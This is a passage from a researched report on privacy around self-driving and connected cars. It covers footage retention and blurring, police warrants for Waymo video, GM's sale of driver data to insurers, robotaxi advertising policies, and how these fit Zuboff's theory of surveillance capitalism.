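A company that saves the same amount of footage every day would eventually hold about 180 times as much under a 15-year limit as under a 30-day limit. This matters for people who pass the same cars repeatedly. On a street where one car passes every hour, the regular walker in the earlier example would meet about three a month. If the cars saved every encounter, the company would have about three sightings of the walker on file under a 30-day limit and could have more than 500 under a 15-year limit.

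A short retention limit doesn't protect people on the busiest streets, where a month might produce 80 sightings. It also prevents engineers from searching old footage for a problem they have just discovered. A company could reduce that loss by deleting ordinary scenes after a month and keeping footage of selected failures for longer, with faces and plates covered.

A company has to delete every copy of the footage, including backups and files held by labelling contractors. In the Key Largo case, a hacker recovered a recording that the car had marked for deletion. A company can guard against this by encrypting each day's footage with a separate key and destroying the key when the retention period ends. Any forgotten encrypted copies then become unreadable, although a model trained on the footage may still have memorised parts of it.

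### What published datasets do

Researchers who publish driving data often combine several of these measures. For MicroVision, the person collecting the data displayed a sign with a notice to passers-by about the recording and contact details for questions and removal requests. Rasch and Pai used a commercial service to blur the faces and plates before release, and the Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the project.

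*PAVE* (2025), a dataset from autonomous cars already in production, automatically obscures faces and license plates to comply with Chinese privacy law. It releases still images from the middle of 11-second driving segments, so a person is harder to follow through a scene than in continuous video.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a harder task in *BATON* because they wanted to study when drivers switch driver-assistance software on and off. Their dataset contains 204.9 hours of driving by 173 people, with video of both the road and the cabin. Anyone can download the main research package, which contains features calculated from the cabin video instead of the video itself. The researchers also replaced exact coordinates with facts such as the type of road, speed limit and number of lanes. They blurred the faces of passengers and any faces and plates visible outside, and staff spot-checked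 the results.

Researchers who need the full set of raw video must pass strict screening. Drivers gave explicit permission for research use and can withdraw their recordings at any time, but passers-by did not have that choice. The main package is enough to reproduce every result in the paper, but it doesn't show that features could teach a car to drive, because the predictions were weak. At one false alarm per hour, the best model caught only 7% of the moments when drivers switched the software on. Predictions that a driver was about to take back control, made before the driver touched the pedals or steering wheel, were little better than guesses.

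### What companies could use now

Strong blurring of faces and license plates is ready to use on clips that people label, especially clips used to train object detectors. Some cars already select footage on board, and companies could delete ordinary street footage after a short time without new technology. A company could adopt all three measures and still train on video.

Replacing real faces with generated ones is promising where head direction matters, though the best results so far come from a slow research system. Replacing whole bodies still damages the images too much for general use. Text descriptions have not been tested on driving, and federated learning could supplement a central archive but would not replace it.

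The biggest technical obstacle is a lack of evidence about complete driving systems. Losing half a point on a detection benchmark is a small drop, but a company would want to know whether the loss comes from rare scenes involving pedestrians. Blurring can also affect models differently. A world model that learned only from blurred people would probably generate blurred people, and a driving network trained in that simulated world would then encounter unblurred people on the road.

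Companies also need some original images as evidence. After a crash, an investigator may need to see whether a driver was looking at the road, or to read a license plate to trace a witness. That justifies keeping a restricted, encrypted copy of the crash recording, but not leaving faces visible in millions of unrelated training clips.

Cost explains some of the remaining reluctance, because covering every face takes computing power and checking the results takes staff. Dataset publishers have to accept that cost because outsiders will see the images. A company that keeps its footage private can avoid it, even when it has the tools. Waymo, for example, has them, since it already blurs the clips it sends to people who ask for recordings of themselves.

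## When do police and governments get the footage?

A detective with a court order can demand more than the blurred clip Waymo sends to members of the public. Police in Chandler and Mesa, two Phoenix suburbs, have used Waymo's recordings since the company began testing there in 2016, according to *Law enforcement using Waymo video footage to solve cases*, a 2022 report by the local television station ABC15. The footage police receive depends largely on what the company still has when they ask.

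### From recording to evidence

Police first have to learn that a robotaxi was nearby. Waymo told 404 Media in 2025 that requests often follow eyewitness accounts or other video. A moving car is unlikely to have filmed a particular place at a particular moment. On the Palo Alto street where a Waymo passed every two and a half minutes, each car would have been within 50 metres of a given doorway for about seven seconds. Together the cars would have covered the doorway for just under three minutes an hour, or about 5% of the time. With one car an hour, coverage would fall to 0.2%.

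Chuck Trapani, a Mesa police sergeant, told ABC15 that officers get video from Waymo through a search warrant. They establish probable cause, which means reasonable grounds to believe that a search will produce evidence of a crime, and apply for the warrant. Waymo releases the video after a judge signs it. Shops and homeowners often hand over their recordings without a warrant when an officer asks.

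A subpoena also orders someone to produce evidence, but it is easier to get than a warrant. A prosecutor, and in some cases a government agency, can issue one without first showing a judge probable cause. Waymo has given different descriptions of what it requires. In 2022 a spokesperson mentioned a valid warrant, while in 2025 the company listed a warrant, subpoena or court order. The difference matters to bystanders because they will usually never hear of the request, so a judge may be the only person outside the police and the company who considers whether it is justified.

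Waymo then reviews the request, and its stated policy is to challenge, limit or reject any that lack a legal basis or are too broad. A request for two minutes of video from one car at one junction is narrow, but a request for everything the fleet recorded in a neighbourhood that day would include thousands of people with no connection to the crime.

Waymo's privacy policy gives it more freedom than these statements suggest. The company may disclose personal information to comply with a "governmental request", a clause that doesn't mention a warrant, although other passages refer to "enforceable" requests. It may also disclose information to protect the safety, rights or property of Waymo, its customers or other people, where the law requires or permits it. In some cases, Waymo could therefore relax its practice of insisting on a court document without changing the policy.

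Waymo can call the police about a problem it sees on video without waiting for a request. Its support staff may review recorded cabin video after someone reports an issue, and in urgent cases they can watch a trip live, according to a support page quoted by 404 Media.

Safety regulators can also request footage. In an investigation of Waymo, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requested all video from each car involved in a reportable crash, from 30 seconds before contact until the crash was over. NHTSA doesn't need to suspect anyone of a crime to make such a request.

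Police have also sought footage from Teslas. Tesla says it does not receive Dashcam or Sentry Mode video, so officers have to get those recordings from the car's owner.

### The first cases

In one of the early Arizona cases, a Waymo employee behind the wheel of one of the company's cars honked at a motorcyclist, who later approached him in a car park and lifted his shirt to show a gun. Waymo contacted the police, but they still obtained a warrant for the video. The motorcyclist pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and received 18 months' probation.

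By 2022, San Francisco's police department was telling officers in a training document, obtained by the news site Vice, that autonomous vehicles record their surroundings continuously and could "help with investigative leads". The department added that investigators had already used them several times. However, police can collect only the footage that the company has saved.

In 2023 Bloomberg found at least nine warrants for self-driving car footage in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. The cases included a San Francisco homicide, burglaries, hit-and-runs and an attempted kidnapping, according to extracts in Schneier's blog post *Self-Driving Cars Are Surveillance Cameras on Wheels* (2023). In every case that Bloomberg reviewed, police collected footage soon after getting the warrant. Bloomberg often could not tell whether prosecutors had used the recordings, and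 in a few cases lawyers or police said the recordings had played no part or were only a formality.

Bloomberg also explained that fleets appeal to detectives because it is easier to request footage from one company with a large archive and staff assigned to answer requests than from every business on a street.

That convenience worries the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital civil liberties group. It warns that a fleet's recordings could be combined into a record of someone's commute, visits to friends and trips to a doctor or lawyer. The group wants strong privacy laws that cover the data the cars process and police access to it. It has also asked whether police can get a live view through the cameras. In the cases described here, police received or sought recordings.

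### Los Angeles in 2025

In April 2025 the Los Angeles police published a Waymo clip on YouTube, asking for help identifying a speeding driver who had hit a pedestrian and fled. The clip showed the moments before the collision. It was labelled "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information", according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. Jeffrey's *Robotaxis are quietly recording everything, and police are using the footage* describes the clip as brief and grainy, and says the result of the investigation is unclear.

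Two months later, during protests in the city against immigration raids, demonstrators vandalised Waymo cars and set some on fire. Time relayed one report that they did this partly to block traffic, and noted that some social media users saw the cars as part of a police surveillance state. In San Francisco, an activist from the group Safe Street Rebel described the cars to Gazetteer as "drones on the ground".

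According to Neuman, there is no evidence that police used Waymo video of the protesters. The fear was still reasonable, because the April case had shown that police could obtain such footage, and a protester had no way to check whether they had done so. Burning the cars may have increased the risk, because it made Waymo the victim of a crime, as its employee had been in Mesa, and gave the company its own reason to share a recording with police.

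### A getaway car with no useful video

Around the start of 2026, a man took a Waymo to a yoga studio in San Francisco, stole an armful of men's shorts and left in the same car. In April the police served a warrant on Waymo for the rider's account details and for video from inside and outside the car. They got nothing that identified him, according to Carscoops' *A Thief’s Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching*, based on a San Francisco Chronicle story.

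Waymo had already deleted the cabin video, which was probably the best recording of the man's face. The account details did not lead to a suspect either, and Carscoops suggests the man may have used stolen credentials or a disposable phone.

The outside video was no help because, according to Carscoops, Waymo's exterior cameras always blur faces. That seems to conflict with Waymo's privacy notice for Europe. There, the company tells the public that its data may include their faces and licence plates, so it must handle unblurred images at some stage. Waymo may have destroyed the originals before the warrant arrived, or it may have kept them and given the police a blurred copy. If it kept them, a court could in principle order the company to produce them.

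The deletion also suggests that Waymo keeps ordinary cabin video for no more than about four or five months, at least for trips that nobody has reported. A shorter police delay or a longer retention period might have changed the outcome, but longer retention would also have preserved video of every other rider in those months.

In a Los Angeles case the previous year, police stopped a Waymo carrying a man who had fled a grocery store theft and arrested him without needing archived footage.

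### Unanswered requests in Phoenix

Waymo has also withheld video of crimes in which its own cars were hit. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes reported to police in the Phoenix area between September 2020 and December 2024 were hit-and-runs. Per mile, that was 2.4 times the rate for other drivers in Maricopa County, though Waymo says it may report crashes more consistently than other drivers do.

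In Chandler in 2023, a driver hit a Waymo carrying two passengers and left. One passenger photographed the licence plate. Officers repeatedly asked Waymo for its video, never received it, and eventually stopped working on the case. In Mesa the following year, a Waymo representative cited privacy and described the other vehicle only as a silver Honda SUV.

Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order to release footage. The police records describe requests, and the Phoenix Focal does not report that officers followed them with warrants. Officers may not have thought a dented bumper justified applying for one.

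Two outsiders suspect another motive. Josh Kolsrud, a defence lawyer and former prosecutor, thinks Waymo may want to limit its liability. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous vehicles at George Mason University, thinks companies may not want courts to see cars braking for things that aren't there. Neither offered evidence. A company could refuse these requests to protect riders' privacy or to protect itself, so the refusals don't show which motive matters more. But Waymo approached the police after the road-rage incident in Mesa, so it can choose to cooperate when its own staff or cars are the victims.

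### The teenagers in San Mateo

On 6 July 2026 a Waymo representative called the police in San Mateo, California, about two passengers. On the cabin camera they appeared to be drunk and firing a gun out of the window, according to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026). Waymo remotely sent the car into a car park, according to *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026). Waymo's operator told the passengers that the car was having problems. About half a dozen officers then ordered out the passengers, two 15-year-olds whose gun fired water beads.

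Jeanine Luna, a police spokesperson, told Neuman that the detention was "wholly appropriate" because officers had received a report of a gun being fired from a moving vehicle. The police released the teenagers to their parents without arresting them. Luna also said that they had been free to leave the car before officers arrived. But Waymo had told the teenagers about a fault, so they may not have known the police were coming.

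Without being asked, Waymo verbally described to the police what its camera showed, but according to FindLaw, the police were waiting for the video itself before deciding on charges. It is unclear what first drew Waymo's attention. Police credited the company's systems, but a bystander had also photographed the teenagers hanging out of the car. Waymo did not answer NPR's questions about the case.

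Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy at the MIT Sloan School of Management, told Neuman that laws already govern when carriers must report danger or protect people. He worries that companies could use such duties as a pretext for "blanket, indiscriminate accumulation of identifiable data for unspecified future purposes". Schneier, who accepts some supervision of passengers, pointed out that most Uber rides already have a camera recording the back seat.

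These positions are compatible, because responding to an apparent shooting requires a live view and perhaps a recording of that one trip, not the archive of uneventful trips that Acquisti considers dangerous. Riders would also need to know what prompts a call to the police, which Waymo describes on its support page only as "certain circumstances".

In November 2026 Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said that the company considers police access to footage only after a formal legal request, such as a search warrant or court order, and then weighs the scope of the request against its legal duties, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process*. Her statement covers requests that come from the police, but in San Mateo Waymo contacted them first.

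### How often police ask

Waymo does not disclose how often it complies with police requests, Gizmodo reported in 2025, citing Wired. Its sister company Google reports that it received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. Neuman writes that this total includes Waymo, though Waymo describes itself as independent of Google. Google does not give a separate figure for Waymo, so readers can learn almost nothing about robotaxis from the total.

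That leaves the nine warrants Bloomberg counted, a partial figure from two places in 2023, when Waymo's fleet was much smaller. A useful report would list warrants, subpoenas and emergency disclosures separately, and include how many Waymo refused or narrowed. Google's reports show that a company can publish such figures without naming suspects.

### Car footage as a national security risk

Governments also worry about what another country might learn from the footage. A car that films every street it uses will sometimes film a military base or a minister's home, and its manufacturer may have to obey a foreign government.

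China acted on this concern against Tesla. In March 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the government had restricted the use of Teslas by military personnel and staff of important state companies. Musk responded that Tesla would be shut down if it used its cars to spy. Tesla then set up a data centre in China to store data from cars sold there. In 2022 a local traffic police official told Reuters that Beidaihe, the resort where Chinese leaders meet in summer, would bar Teslas for at least two months.

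The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued rules for all carmakers in August 2021. The rules classify several kinds of data as "important", including street video that shows faces or licence plates, and traffic data from around military and government sites. Companies must store this data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. If a company can't get consent from people filmed outside the car, it must anonymise the images before they leave the vehicle, by deleting frames that identify people or obscuring their faces.

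In April 2024 China's carmakers' association announced that Tesla's Shanghai-built cars had met four of these data requirements, including anonymising faces outside the car. Tesla then said that local authorities had lifted their restrictions. This is evidence that a company can obscure bystanders' faces across a customer fleet when a government makes it a condition of doing business. But the same rules keep the data where the Chinese authorities can get it, so they give people in China little protection from their own government.

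Government restrictions also affect training. In January 2025 Musk told investors that China would not let Tesla send training video out of the country, and that the United States would not let it train its software in China. Tesla was instead using simulation and publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule banning connected passenger vehicles with certain technology from companies tied to China or Russia, arguing that these suppliers could collect sensitive data or interfere with the cars remotely. The rule does not limit what American companies record on American streets. It covers communications software and automated-driving software from model year 2027, and communications hardware from model year 2030. Its definition of a communications system excludes equipment used only for sensing, such as cameras and lidar, so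 a carmaker could still use a Chinese camera if the software and radio sending its images came from elsewhere.

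## How do companies make money from the data their cars collect?

A company can sell other companies records of how its customers drive, use information about those customers for advertising, license footage or maps of the roads, or use recordings to improve software that it sells. The best-documented sales were of data from ordinary cars and included no video.

### What General Motors collected

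General Motors (GM), the American maker of Chevrolet and Cadillac cars, launched its connected-car service, OnStar, in 1996. At first it connected drivers to a representative who could send help in an emergency. A later feature, Smart Driver, gave drivers badges and feedback on their driving.

The *Complaint* against GM by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, describes two data-collecting programs. One recorded a car's position every three seconds from when the driver switched on the ignition, along with its speed, its direction and the time. A car driven for an hour a day would produce about 438,000 positions a year. From 2019, each position also carried an identifier linked to that car. GM's contracts called for coordinates precise to about 11 centimetres, and the records were detailed enough to trace one car as it circled a hospital car park.

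The other program ran in the cars of Smart Driver users. It logged hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds over 80 miles per hour and seat-belt use, and sent the log to GM at the end of each trip.

### Who paid for it

GM sold data on driving events to Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which compile reports on people for insurers. WardsAuto, reporting on a Texas lawsuit, dates the first Verisk contract to October 2015 and the LexisNexis contract to August 2019. Both companies also received drivers' names, addresses and vehicle identification numbers.

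The contracts gave GM a reason to keep collecting data. Texas alleges that LexisNexis paid GM several million dollars at the start, with possible further revenue later, according to PropertyCasualty360's *General Motors, OnStar at head of line in data trafficking suit* (2024). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that GM stood to gain as long as the two companies kept receiving its data and updating their ratings for insurers.

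From 2018, GM licensed the location data separately to Wejo, a British data company in which it bought a 35% stake. After Wejo went bankrupt, GM licensed the data to the engineering firm Jacobs. With GM's approval, these companies passed the data on to others for planning roads, analysing outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops. GM later let Wejo's customers see which radio station a driver was listening to.

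GM created the location program for internal use and first ran it on about 500,000 cars. It expanded the program to about nine million cars because a contract with one of the data buyers required it, not to provide anything drivers had asked for.

### How drivers came to be enrolled

GM argues that its user terms allowed it to share driver data, according to The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026). In their complaint, the states allege that most Smart Driver users signed up at dealerships, where GM paid staff incentives tied to enrolment (Richards, 2026, *GM, OnStar agree to $220M settlement over alleged sale of driver data*).

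One GM enrolment screen combined Smart Driver with maintenance alerts under a single "I Accept" button, so a buyer who wanted low tyre pressure warnings had to accept both. The screen did not mention selling data. The states also allege that dealership staff often accepted the terms for customers, and that GM told more than 370,000 enrolled drivers through its apps that they had not signed up. The states say GM sold data about nearly 10.3 million drivers in total, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*.

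### What happened to premiums

Verisk and LexisNexis reports typically covered six months of driving. LexisNexis listed each event with its date and time, and some drivers found hundreds of entries. Many learned of the reports only when an insurer used one to refuse them cover, cancel their policy or raise their price. A driver told a GM representative, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company." The FTC does not estimate how many people paid more, or how much more they paid.

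The records were also a crude measure of how safely people drove. GM counted any rapid change of speed as hard braking or hard acceleration, whatever caused it. It therefore recorded a driver who stopped suddenly for a child the same way as one who braked hard after following too closely. Video could show the difference, so insurers may have a reason to want it, but neither the FTC nor California lists video among the data that GM sold.

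Californian drivers avoided the higher premiums because their state prohibits insurers from using driving data to set rates. GM still sold data about hundreds of thousands of them. It told LexisNexis where they had parked, which could include clinics and churches, even though LexisNexis did not use location in its ratings. Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations.

GM collected this data to run OnStar and kept it long after it was no longer needed for that purpose. From 2020, GM sold the data it had kept, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026).

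### The cases against GM

The New York Times reported in March 2024 that GM was selling driving data to Verisk and LexisNexis, and GM ended its contracts with both companies that month. GM continued to send data on driving events to Jacobs until 5 April.

Texas sued GM in August 2024, alleging that it had collected and sold data from more than 14 million vehicles. The lawsuit said more than 1.8 million Texan drivers were affected, while the Texas Attorney General announced over 1.5 million. Texas sought up to $10,000 per violation, which Howard, in *GM warns of unlimited litigation threat for selling private customer data*, calculates as at least $18 billion. That total excludes a further penalty of up to $250,000 that Texas wants for each victim aged 65 or older. Other states have settled for far less.

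The FTC announced a proposed settlement with GM in January 2025 and approved the final order a year later. For five years, GM may not give location or driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies such as Verisk and LexisNexis. For 20 years, it must get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending their location to emergency services. It must also let drivers obtain and delete their data, and switch off precise location tracking if their car has the necessary technology.

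The order carried no fine, and it still lets GM sell location data to companies outside that legal category, such as those that analyse advertising, if drivers agree.

The financial penalties came from the states. California settled for $12.75 million in May 2026. In October, 35 other states and the District of Columbia settled for $220 million, which brought the total to $232.75 million, according to Walford (2026), in *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data*. GM's income from Verisk and LexisNexis was only about $20 million:

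$20 million / 10.3 million drivers ≈ $2 per driver

$232.75 million / $20 million ≈ 12

GM earned about $2 per driver and later paid the states about 12 times what it made from these sales in total. The $20 million does not include the location licences.

Under the October settlement, GM can no longer treat a pre-ticked box or acceptance of general terms as consent, and it must warn drivers if their data may affect their insurance. It must delete driving data from before 16 January 2025 unless the driver agrees to let GM keep it, with exceptions for safety, warranties and legal duties. Drivers receive none of the money, and GM did not admit wrongdoing.

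In April 2026 a federal judge in Georgia allowed most claims in a proposed nationwide class action against GM, Verisk and LexisNexis to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026). Honda and Hyundai also supplied data to Verisk, under similar agreements signed in 2017 and 2018 respectively.

### Arity collects from phones

Arity, a subsidiary of the American insurer Allstate, obtains driving data mainly from phones. Texas sued both companies in January 2025. The state alleges that Arity paid developers to include its tracking code in apps such as Life360, a family-location app, and used the code to collect location and movement data from more than 45 million Americans. Allstate could use the data to price its policies, and Arity sold access to other insurers. Texas also alleges that Arity bought data from carmakers, including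 Toyota and Mazda. Allstate responded that Arity obtains consent and complies with the law.

As in the GM case, the insurance industry pays companies that can reach drivers. GM collected the data itself and sold it, whereas Arity paid app developers to include its tracking code. Arity can score millions of drivers this way without using cameras. Phone data is less reliable than car data, however, because a phone in a speeding car may belong to a passenger.

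### Advertising to robotaxi riders

A robotaxi company knows its riders' names and destinations and has video of them in the car. In April 2025 Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher who looks for unreleased app features, posted a draft Waymo privacy page. According to Gizmodo's *Waymo Considering Using In-Vehicle Cameras to Sell Ads and Train Its AI*, the draft included a notice that Waymo might share data to tailor ads and offers to riders' interests. A separate setting would let riders opt out of having their personal information, including "interior camera data associated with your identity", used to train generative AI.

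The draft linked cabin video to training and riders' data in general to advertising. It did not say that Waymo would use the video for advertising, though several headlines gave that impression.

Waymo did not dispute that the page was real, but said the text was a placeholder that misrepresented the feature. It told reporters it had "no plans to use this data for targeted ads" and said its machine-learning systems are not designed to identify individuals from the data. Waymo confirmed that it trains models on the data, and said the feature would let riders opt out of this training. Its August 2026 privacy policy does not mention such an opt-out.

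In that policy, Waymo states that it may "share" and "sell" identifiers and electronic network activity with advertising partners, including social media platforms. Under California law, "selling" means exchanging data for anything of value, not only money, and "sharing" means disclosing data for advertising based on what someone does across different companies' sites and apps.

The clause therefore does not prove that advertisers pay Waymo. Waymo may instead be paying to advertise. For example, it could give a social network a list of its riders' email addresses, and the network could match them with its users and charge Waymo to advertise to those people or to others like them. Waymo would profit from any extra rides. It does not publish how much it earns or spends in this way.

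This clause covers identifiers, including names, phone numbers, email addresses and device identifiers, and network activity, including how a rider uses the app and the screens in the car. It does not cover camera footage or trip locations. The policy puts cabin video in a separate category for audio and visual information, and trip locations in another.

Other parts of the policy are broader. Waymo reserves the right to use "your information" to personalise advertisements, without limiting this to certain types of data. It also draws inferences from the information it collects, including cabin video, and may use them to choose the advertisements riders see. This wording would therefore allow Waymo to use inferences from video in its own advertising, though nothing indicates that it does. Its terms for Europe are narrower, because the data they list for personalised advertising includes riders'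 preferred locations and inferences about them but not camera recordings.

Privacy notices are also weak evidence of what a company does. GM told Californians in its privacy notice that it did not sell driving or location data, while it was selling both.

### Licensing roads and footage

Uber collects street video for other companies. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020, so it can supply several developers without helping them compete against a self-driving system of its own. Its contracts allow partners to use the footage only for their own self-driving research and development, and prohibit them from identifying or profiling the people filmed.

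Uber's notice doesn't include a price. The partners might pay in cash, or Uber might benefit mainly from having more self-driving cars available to carry its customers. Either way, Uber gains from covering more streets and recording more varied scenes.

Uber does not blur faces in the training footage because it thinks driving software needs cues such as eye contact and quick turns of the head. The pedestrian experiments only weakly support this. Blurring would also add to Uber's costs and might make the footage less attractive to partners.

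Companies that sell maps need much less data than video contains. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance chips and cameras, builds maps from the cars that carry its equipment. The chip analyses the images in the car and uploads the positions of features such as lane markings and signs. Mobileye has said this takes about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, so the map data for 500 kilometres of road takes up as much space as a five-megabyte video clip. Carmakers pay for driver-assistance systems that use the maps, and Mobileye can supply the maps without receiving pictures of passers-by.

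Nexar, which sells dashcams to motorists, is closer to Uber because its product includes images. It uses footage from customers' cameras to supply road information to public authorities and companies. A lane map doesn't need to show people, but a buyer who wants to see a blocked pavement or a near miss needs the images.

### Recordings that a company keeps for itself

Waymo and Tesla gain most from street footage by keeping it for their own use, because selling it would help their competitors catch up. Waymo uses camera recordings to make maps and to test and improve its cars, then charges passengers for rides. Tesla sells driver-assistance software to people who own its cars, and Wayve supplies driving software to carmakers such as Nissan.

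None of these companies publishes a value for its recordings, but the cost of replacing them gives a rough idea. Suppose that a survey car and its driver cost $50 an hour, an invented figure. The extra driving that NVIDIA's researchers estimated for a further 1% and 5% cut in error would then cost:

4,000 hours × $50 = $200,000

273,000 hours × $50 ≈ $14 million

Finding 1,000 examples of an event that happens once in a million miles takes about a billion miles of driving, or 40 million hours. At the same price of $50 an hour, that would cost $2 billion, 100 times what GM earned from Verisk and LexisNexis. Tesla owners drive a billion miles in under a month, at their own expense. Most of the data's value comes from the driving and very little from storage, because a fleet can quickly replace footage of uneventful streets.

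A large archive can still be valuable for uses that nobody has planned. GM has already found a new use for stored information by selling old OnStar data. Waymo's policy allows it to pass "any and all personal information" to the other party in a merger or a sale of the business, and a buyer might value the footage even if Waymo no longer needed it for driving.

### Video or behaviour?

| Source of income | Who pays whom | What the data contains | Published sum |
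|---|---|---|---|
| Driving records | Verisk and LexisNexis paid GM | Named drivers' speed, braking, seat-belt use and some locations | About $20 million |
| Location data | Wejo, then Jacobs, licensed it from GM | Positions every three seconds | None |
| Advertising | Advertising partners may give Waymo something of value; riders pay for any extra trips | Identifiers and use of the app | None |
| Road footage | Uber's partners receive it, on undisclosed terms | Video, lidar and radar of streets | None |
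| Maps | Carmakers pay Mobileye | Positions of lanes and signs | None |
| Better driving software | Passengers, car owners and carmakers pay the developer | Selected video, with the car's speed and steering | None |

Insurers and advertisers pay companies for data about how people behave, and they need to know whom the data describes. These records are very cheap to store. If each position GM records takes up 100 bytes, an hour of driving a day produces about 44 megabytes a year, while one camera's compressed video takes up 3.6 gigabytes an hour. The low storage cost helps explain why GM found it worthwhile to sell records for about $2 a driver. Of these businesses, GM's sales come closest to what Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, because the buyers wanted to predict how much each driver would cost to insure.

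Companies that develop driving software, and those that supply them with footage, profit from video of a wide variety of scenes and have little use for a long record of one person. A clip of a pedestrian stepping off a kerb is equally useful for training driving software whoever she is, whereas GM's driving records would have been useless for pricing anyone's insurance without names and vehicle numbers.

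## Is this surveillance capitalism?

GM sold records of named drivers to companies that rate drivers for insurers. Waymo trains its software on video of people whose names it doesn't need. The term surveillance capitalism fits GM's practice much better than Waymo's. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, set out the theory in a 2015 article about Google, *Big other*, and expanded it in her 2019 book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

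### Zuboff's theory

Zuboff starts with the records people left when they used Google's search engine in its early years. Each search showed how someone spelled and phrased the query, what they clicked, how long they stayed and where they were. Google at first stored these records haphazardly and ignored them. Its engineers then realised that they could use them to teach the search engine to give better results, and also used them for features such as spell check and translation. Zuboff (2019), in *How Google Discovered the Value of Surveillance*, an extract from the book, calls this the *behavioural value reinvestment cycle*. Google put all the value it got from people's data back into a service for those same people.

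The cycle left Google with nothing to sell, and after the dot-com crash, under pressure from investors, the company began using the records to match advertisements to users. According to The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff traces the change to a patent on targeted advertising that Google filed in 2003. Zuboff's *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* reports that Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

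Her theory has five elements:

- **Raw material.** A company claims people's experience, usually without asking, and turns it into data.
- **Reinvestment.** The company uses some of the data to improve the service.
- **Behavioural surplus.** The company also holds data that is "more than what is required for product and service improvements".
- **Prediction products.** From the surplus, it calculates what people will do now, soon and later.
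- **Behavioural futures markets.** Other businesses pay for the predictions because they profit from knowing what people will do.

Zuboff does not object to reinvestment, and she distinguishes surveillance capitalism from the sensors and algorithms it uses. Her example of a healthier business is Apple's iPod. Customers paid for the device, and Apple improved it to sell more. A car with cameras could fit either business model, depending on what the company does with the recordings.

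In her 2015 article, Zuboff lists Google's self-driving cars among the sensors that would supply data about people and places. She also discusses insurers that monitor driving and lenders that can stop a car from starting when its owner misses a payment. She later argued that companies try to shape behaviour because that makes it easier to predict.

### The earlier case of Street View

In 2007, Google launched Street View, a collection of street photographs taken from cars. Zuboff uses it to show how a company claims raw material. Google did not ask residents for permission to photograph their homes. German authorities then discovered that some of the cars also carried scanners that collected data from private Wi-Fi networks as they drove past.

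The US communications regulator reported that Google had intentionally intercepted "payload data", the contents of what people were sending, for business purposes. Many of Google's supervisors and engineers had reviewed the code and design documents. Google paid $7 million to settle a case brought by 38 states and the District of Columbia, or about $180,000 each.

Zuboff sees a method in this. The company enters undefended territory and carries on until it meets resistance. It then wears down its opponents in court or pays a fine that is small compared with its gains.

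Self-driving companies have followed the first part of this pattern by filming streets without asking residents. They have also changed their practices in response to resistance. Tesla obscured bystanders' faces in China when the government made this a condition of removing restrictions on its cars.

Google needed the photographs to publish pictures of streets, but it did not need the messages that the same cars collected from Wi-Fi networks. Waymo's and Tesla's privacy notices describe nothing comparable to the Wi-Fi scanners. However, the public learned about Google's scanners from the authorities, so a company's own description is not enough to show that its cars collect nothing similar.

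### Four practices against the five elements

| | Driving scores for insurers | Advertising to riders | Training on bystanders' footage | Keeping footage indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw material** | Yes, and many drivers did not know | Yes, under a policy riders accept | Yes, without asking | Yes |
| **Reinvestment** | Slight: badges and feedback | No | Yes, in a service for other people | Yes, for rare events and failures |
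| **Surplus** | Yes | Yes | Only what training does not need | Yes, for most ordinary scenes |
| **Prediction products** | Yes | Probably, made by advertising partners | No; the car uses its predictions itself | None known |
| **Futures market** | Yes | Yes, but Waymo may be a buyer | No | None known |

### Driving scores

GM's sales match each step of the theory. GM returned some of the data's value to Smart Driver users as feedback, then sold the same records to Verisk and LexisNexis, whose reports helped insurers judge how much a driver was likely to cost them. GM supplied the raw material, and other companies made and bought the predictions. Zuboff had named insurance as one of the industries where markets for such predictions were spreading.

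GM is an awkward case for Zuboff's history because it is her main example of the older capitalism. She writes that Google was to surveillance capitalism what GM had been to managerial capitalism, in which companies depended on the public as workers and customers. GM employed 735,000 people in 1965, while Google had never employed more than 75,000 by 2016. She argues that surveillance capitalists no longer rely on people as consumers, but GM still relied on drivers to buy its cars, and its roughly $20 million from Verisk and LexisNexis was a sideline.

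GM treated its customers' behaviour as Google did, so the sale of driving scores was surveillance capitalism, even though GM as a whole is still a carmaker.

### Advertising

Waymo's advertising fits surveillance capitalism less closely. Its privacy policy allows it to share riders' identifiers and records of their app use with advertising partners. Waymo does not need to share either with a social network to complete a trip, so data used this way is surplus by Zuboff's definition. The partners probably use it to predict who will respond to an advertisement.

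Waymo's place in that market is unclear. If it pays to advertise to people like its riders, it is buying predictions, as any online advertiser does. If partners paid Waymo for access to its riders, it would be selling surplus.

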